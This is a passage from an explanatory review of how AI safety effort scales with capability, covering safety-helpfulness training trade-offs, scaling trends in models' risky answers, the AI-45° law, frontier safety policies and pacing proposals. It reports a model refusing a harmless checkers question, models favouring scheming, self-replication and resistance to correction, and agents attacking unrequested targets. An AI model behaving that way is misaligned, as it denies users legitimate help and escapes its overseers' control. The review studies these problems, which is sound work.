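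Plaut calls the result a trend line, and other scores in the same paper show that better combinations exist. One evaluator gave GPT-5.1 2.51 for safety and 2.60 for helpfulness, which made it much safer than Phi 4 before Plaut's training (1.74) and almost as helpful (2.69). The training data included records of such behavior, but none of the trained models learned to reproduce it. The combined training had only 2,093 or 3,580 pairs, depending on the evaluator, while each of the single-score datasets had more than 10,000. More data might have helped, or DPO might be the wrong tool. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) listed as an open problem which trade-offs between safety and performance are fundamental, and Plaut's experiments do not resolve it.

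A developer can also leave the agent as it is and add a separate check. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) describes a risk verifier, a component that critiques each action an agent proposes. The verifier made agents significantly safer without making them less helpful, but it required extra computation.

### Looking up a rule before applying it

In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to improve the trade-off between safety and helpfulness for models that reason before they answer. Developers often train such models on examples whose reasoning cites safety rules, and Wang and colleagues argue that this teaches the models to match patterns. A model trained this way refused to explain how to beat one's wife at checkers because its reasoning had linked the question to a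 rule on harassment.

Their alternative separates finding a rule from reasoning about it. The model gets a tool that retrieves entries from a document of 107 safety rules. It decides whether to consult the document, then considers whether a retrieved rule applies to the request. Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on about 3,500 examples of this process, then used reinforcement learning to reward safe responses to harmful requests and real answers to harmless ones. Since the models tended to consult the rules too often, the training gave extra weight to whichever choice was rarer, consulting them or not.

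The table compares each model before and after training. The last column is calculated from four of the five refusal tests, excluding OR-Bench.

| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests (%) | Harmless requests refused, five tests (%) | Harmless requests refused, without OR-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.7 → 98.9 | 6.0 → 6.0 | 2.6 → 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.9 → 99.0 | 5.1 → 4.3 | 2.6 → 4.1 |
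| Qwen3-14B | 73.8 → 98.6 | 5.9 → 5.8 | 3.5 → 5.5 |

On these tests, the method achieved a better trade-off between safety and helpfulness than other training had. By comparison, STAR-1, which builds the rules into its training examples, brought the 8-billion-parameter model to 91.2 percent safe responses but made it refuse 18.9 percent of harmless requests. The five-test average overstates the method's improvement over the untrained models, because refusals fell sharply on OR-Bench, and the harmless requests used in training came from a larger OR-Bench collection. On the other four tests, average refusals rose at every model size. The trade-off is still very good. For the 8-billion-parameter model, unsafe responses fell from 31 to 1 percent, while refusals on those four tests rose by about 1.5 points.

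The trained models also reasoned slightly worse, scoring on average 1.1 to 2.5 points lower than untrained models with the same retrieval tool across five tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The model that graded the safety tests had also supplied rewards during training, so part of the safety gain may come from fitting that grader. Plaut guards against this problem by swapping evaluators. Wang and colleagues tested only responses to chat requests, so it is not known whether their method would lift an agent above Plaut's line.

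The same training recipe left 1.0 to 1.4 percent of responses unsafe at all three model sizes, with no steady rise from the smallest to the largest. Over this range, larger models did not need more training examples to reach a similar level of safety. This is weak evidence about the safety scaling law, because the largest model was only 3.5 times the size of the smallest, and scores this close to perfect can hide differences in how hard each model was to make safe.

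### Experiments that vary scale

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, covered a much wider range by training 255 models themselves. They used one architecture and three collections of text, and varied the training compute a hundredfold, from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. They gave the models questions from 154 datasets about risky behavior and measured the probability each model assigned to the risky answer.

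The results differed by type of risk. On all three text collections, answers in favor of self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication became more likely as compute increased. The likelihood of answers in favor of scheming held steady on two collections and declined slightly on the third. For incorrigibility, or resistance to correction, it was nearly flat on one collection and declined on the other two. The steepest of these declines was only 0.39 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, or less than 0.8 points over the whole range.

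To compare such trends, Held and colleagues fit what they call a relative scaling law:

G(F) = γ · F^Δβ

G is the ratio between a model's errors on two sets of test questions, F is compute, γ reflects the initial gap, and Δβ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. If Δβ is positive, the gap widens as models grow. With a hypothetical Δβ of 0.05, a hundredfold increase in compute would raise the ratio by 26 percent. Self-improvement was the baseline for the risk questions. Performance on influence and self-replication improved at about the same rate as the baseline, while performance on scheming and incorrigibility improved more slowly. A single exponent for "risk" would average over these different trends.

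The Held models had no safety training and no tools. Agreeing with a statement about gaining influence is also very different from trying to gain it. Developers now train their largest models with more than 100,000 times as much compute as any of the Held models.

The evidence on scale is more limited for agents. In Plaut's tests, Llama 3.1 scored 1.39 out of 3 for safety with 8 billion parameters and 1.53 with 70 billion. The stricter evaluator's scores were 0.90 and 0.98. The larger model ran in a compressed form, which may have affected its score. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* likewise concludes that more capable models may not close the gap between recognizing a risk and avoiding it.

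Risk also depends on how capable the attacker is. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found that attacks by one language model on another succeed much less often once the target is more capable than the attacker. A model could therefore become more vulnerable after release, even if it doesn't change, as more capable attackers become available.

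### The missing experiment

The training experiments can show what safety training itself changed, unlike SafeBench and other comparisons of released models. Alami and colleagues can attribute Falcon's improvement to training on 47,077 pairs of responses. But they did not repeat the training with half or twice as many pairs, so their result does not show how the improvement depends on the number of pairs.

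To estimate the exponents a and b, researchers would need to vary both capability and safety effort. They could take a family of agents with a wide range of capability, train copies of each agent with different amounts of the same safety training, and measure the remaining harm in realistic tasks. They would also have to track helpfulness, since an agent that refuses everything would look perfectly safe.

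Such a study would need a lot of computing power. Plaut's experiments took about 400 days of computing on a single graphics processor, with models of at most 14 billion parameters and one benchmark of simulated tasks. Testing several amounts of training and much larger models would multiply that time, and only a few companies have both the computing power and access to frontier models' weights. None of the experiments described here comes close to covering frontier agents, so developers cannot use them to estimate how much more safety work the next model will need.

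## Proposals and practice: tying safety effort to capability

Developers still have to decide how much safety work to do on each new model. Liu and colleagues favor a rule for this decision, the AI-45° law, and present it as the main direction for future work.

### The AI-45° law

Yang, Lu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) that capability and safety should improve at the same rate. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, a developer who follows the law moves along a line at 45 degrees. Yang and colleagues permit some deviation "within a defined range", though the passage that introduces the law doesn't specify it. They think current development has fallen far below the line and call the result "crippled AI".

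The dangerous region of the graph is the lower right, where capability is high and safety is low. Yang and colleagues put the red lines, which are limits that AI must not cross, in this region. They take five red lines from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with developing weapons, cyberattacks, and deception. The yellow line is an earlier warning. Models below it need only basic testing, while those above it need more rigorous checks and stricter safety protocols.

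Yang and colleagues set the yellow-line warning at the point where a model's capabilities approach a dangerous level. *R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same laboratory, sets the warning at the point where capability begins to outpace safety. A very capable model with excellent safeguards would trigger the first warning but not the second.

### A slope needs units

A 45-degree slope is meaningful only if both axes have comparable units. Suppose a new model raises its capability score from 60 to 80 percent and its safety score from 98 to 99 percent. In percentage points, capability rose 20 times as much as safety, so the developer's path climbs at about 3 degrees. But the model also makes half as many errors and gives half as many unsafe responses. If each halving counts as one unit, the same path climbs at 45 degrees. Yang and colleagues give no reason to prefer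 either scale.

Sun and colleagues run into this problem when they argue that safety is lagging. They plot capability scores against safety scores and find that leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4, score much higher on capability. But the gap depends on how hard both sets of tests are, so a harder capability benchmark would narrow it without making any model safer.

Yang and colleagues call their law a "guiding principle", and a principle can be useful without units. This one seems sound as a warning against a large gain in capability with no gain in safety. But Sun and colleagues also write that a developer who rises above the line may stall innovation unnecessarily, while a brief dip below it is tolerable and a lasting one is dangerous. Developers can't act on that advice without knowing where the line is.

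Shanghai AI Laboratory has also trained a model with the law in mind. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a two-stage method that first improves general capability and then trains for safety and capability together. Both improved, which is evidence that a developer doesn't always have to give up one for the other. But the researchers would again need a common scale to show that both improved at the same rate.

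### From lines to tests

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the laboratory's 2025 risk report, made the lines more concrete by dropping the slope. The researchers tested 18 models in seven risk areas and sorted the results into three zones. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine release with continued monitoring. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control who can use the model. In the red zone, the developer should suspend development, release or both. The researchers drew the lines by describing an unacceptable outcome for each risk, then looking for combinations of setting, attacker and model ability that could lead to it.

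In one test of cyber offense, models had to break into servers and find a hidden piece of text. In another, they had to analyze a vulnerability and develop a working exploit without help. No model crossed the yellow line, although safety scores in this area gradually worsened with newer releases. The researchers tested only models available by 10 July 2025. A year later, agents in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity challenge took unauthorized action against real organizations, so the green result is weak evidence about current models.

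The results for biology and chemistry were less clear. The researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and wrote that firmer claims would need more detailed study. Using zones avoids having to compare capability with safety, but someone still has to decide which zone a model is in.

### Thresholds in place of a slope

Several AI companies have adopted a similar approach in their published frontier safety policies, committing to add safety measures when models reach stated capability thresholds. Required safety effort then rises in steps. A company can require stronger protection against theft for a model able to help make biological weapons, without deciding how many points of safety equal one point of capability.

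Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with more capable models needing a higher level. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the required measures were meant to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. If Anthropic couldn't put them in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. This was close to a safety scaling law in steps, but Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about what such models could do.

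Anthropic (2026) reports that the lower steps worked fairly well. To meet ASL-3, the company developed classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs for material related to chemical and biological weapons. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 at what it considers a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's policy.

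On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported, dropped its pledge to pause. The company gave three reasons for the restructuring:

1. Thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't establish that it was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
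2. Governments had moved slowly, and US policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth.
3. One company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive who put the competitive reason more bluntly to TIME, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

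The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds public safety goals, which the company will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments, and requires a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. These changes should make any gap between the company's safeguards and its recommendations easier to see. However, they don't include the old policy's obligation to stop if the gap gets too large, which was its most important feature for anyone who wanted safety effort to keep up with capability.

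The first and third reasons are also evidence about thresholds in general. Thresholds remove the need for an exchange rate, but a developer still has to measure capability well enough to know when it has reached one. And if Anthropic is right about security, the effort required can jump from manageable to impossible between one threshold and the next. This is Anthropic's own explanation for loosening its rules, so it should be read with some caution, though the RAND finding doesn't depend on it.

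### Slowing capability instead

A developer can also keep safety measures in step with capability by slowing capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slower progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up." His two main worries were that AI's growing ability to build its successors had sharply sped up progress since the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

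In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that includes a speed limit on AI improving itself. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next. Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026) puts the wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this could grow over time. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

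In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would add at most 12 weeks in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. The real delay would probably be shorter, because a company can continue its research with older models while it waits.

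*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a model to quantify how much a delay in AI development would improve safety. Gan, an economist, defines hazard as the monthly rate at which humanity irreversibly loses control of AI, given that it hasn't already done so. In the model, safety research builds a stock of knowledge that reduces the hazard of every later AI system. Gan takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The model assumes that, at full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way.

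A regulator in this scenario wants to keep the hazard below 0.0492 a month and delay AI by no more than a year, so that a rival can't catch up. Gan shows when this is impossible:

1. Without any safety knowledge, merely operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit.
2. Dividing the hazard by 57 means halving it about 5.8 times.
3. With all of the developer's compute devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.
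4. The developer has 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months is too short.

The actual requirement is higher because the developer also needs compute to build the models. One schedule, which starts with a year devoted entirely to safety research, works only if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed value.

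An extra month of delay at the start of the scenario reduces the total risk, but after about month 16 it increases the risk, because a dangerous model is already running and little of the risk is still to come. These results depend on how productive safety research is, which, as Gan points out, nobody has measured in units of hazard. The scenario's 75 percent is also much higher than many other estimates, including the medians of 5 to 10 percent that Gan cites from surveys of AI researchers. Gan's model is best used to see which assumptions the effect of a delay depends on, rather than to forecast risk.

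### Safety as a share of spending

Others have proposed fixing the share of resources that goes to safety. Bengio and colleagues, for example, call for at least a third of AI research and development budgets. In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new superalignment team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. Less than a year later it disbanded the team, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes as the company's only team dedicated to the safety and control of future superhuman systems. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received close to 20 percent.

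Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would have shrunk as the company acquired more chips. If total compute doubled every six months, 20 percent of the 2023 stock would be 1.25 percent of the total after two years.

Figures for what companies actually devote to safety are harder to find than targets. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them, but gives no number. Gan assumes, for illustration, that 5 percent of a developer's compute goes to safety research. Any published share would depend on what the company counted. Preference optimization can make a model safer, more helpful or both, so a company could reasonably count the same training run as safety or product development. The AI Futures Project's proposal for a minimum share counts only published safety research,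 which is easier to check but leaves out work that a company keeps secret for security reasons.

Devoting a larger share of compute to safety may also increase safety learning less than proportionally. Gan assumes that half of a developer's usual safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. The table applies that formula to some of the proposed shares.

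| Share of compute for safety research | Where the share comes from | Speed of safety learning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Gan's illustrative starting point | 1 |
| 20% | OpenAI's pledge, if it applied to all compute | 1.5 |
| 25% | AI Futures Project's example of a minimum | 1.6 |
| 33% | Bengio and colleagues' minimum, applied to compute | 1.8 |
| 100% | Upper limit | 2.7 |

Raising the share of compute devoted to safety from 5 percent to a third, a more than sixfold increase, less than doubles the speed of learning under these assumptions. A fixed share doesn't hold risk constant either. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the developer keeps 5 percent of its compute on safety throughout, and the hazard still rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month. A rule about shares makes the safety effort predictable but leaves the risk uncertain, whereas a limit on hazard does the opposite.

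Many researchers still think the current share is too low. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a survey of machine learning experts in which 70 percent wanted society to prioritize safety research more than it does. Competition may be one reason it doesn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind faster rivals. But competition can also increase safety investment. Using a theoretical model of the AI supply chain, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that competing companies that build products on another company's AI model tend to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The supplier of the underlying AI model, however, may invest too little. The result covers ordinary errors that customers care about and excludes catastrophic risks.

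### When safety gains become capability gains

More spending on safety may not lower risk even if the research succeeds. Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and others developed the safety-performance tradeoff model to describe this problem, and readers can explore it in GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. In the model, competing companies choose how much safety to give up for performance. A safety breakthrough makes any given level of performance less risky, but it also lets a company build a more powerful system at the old level of risk, and a company that holds back may lose to its competitors. Economists call this risk compensation, and a standard example is a driver who goes faster after putting on a seat belt.

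Suppose that in the formula R = k · C^a / S^b, a is 2 and a breakthrough halves the risk at every level of capability. A developer who then increases capability by 41 percent is back at the original risk. If the developer increases it by only 20 percent, risk is still 28 percent lower than before the breakthrough.

*Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, which helped build the app, explains when safety improvements reduce risk. At any given time, performance gains beyond a certain level are prohibitively expensive. Companies already at that limit can't turn extra safety into extra performance, so every safety improvement reduces risk. Companies that have been holding back for safety reasons can still increase performance, so only large safety improvements are guaranteed to reduce risk. Oddly, this implies that safety research may help most when developers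 care least about safety. A safety improvement can also raise total risk in the model, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers unlikely to hold in practice.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether AI companies are at the limit. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that it now has at least a little room. The intensity of the rivalry also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) modeled states instead of companies and found that when the rivalry is only moderate, the state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

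These are models, and nobody has measured how much risk compensation happens in AI. Frontier safety policies suggest one way it could happen. Under Anthropic's original policy, better safeguards allowed the company to train and launch more capable models. A developer who converts every safety gain into capability still holds risk constant, so this isn't necessarily a failure. But the current level of risk may be unacceptable, and extra safety spending won't lower it unless something else limits capability, such as a legal threshold or a mandatory wait.

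### Methods that improve with compute

Developers could favor safety methods that improve as compute grows, instead of reserving a fixed share of the budget for safety. OpenAI's superalignment plan depended on this idea. The company wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a large amount of compute.

The case for such methods rests mostly on growth in compute. Raising safety's share of compute from 5 percent to a third multiplies the compute available for safety by 6.7, but a company can do that only once. If total compute doubles every six months, a constant 5 percent share gives the same increase in about 16 months, and safety compute keeps growing after that. Over several years, the protection gained from each doubling matters more than the size of the share. An automated system that searches for a model's failures might gain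 a lot from more chips, while a method that relies on people writing tests by hand gains little.

In Gan's main scenario, which lacks such methods, safety learning depends on the share of compute rather than the amount, so an eightfold increase in compute doesn't speed it up, while capability research becomes 28 times faster. Amodei is more optimistic and describes current models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight" for safety researchers. Canale's small-scale results also give some reason for optimism, since the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target mostly grew more slowly than capability.

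However, the same growth in compute also helps capability research. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models companies that compete to develop AI and examines whether cheaper compute would make the result safer. Cheaper compute can reduce risk if safety improves faster than performance as compute increases, and a developer may then not need to raise safety's share every year. If performance improves faster, even a generous fixed share can fall behind.
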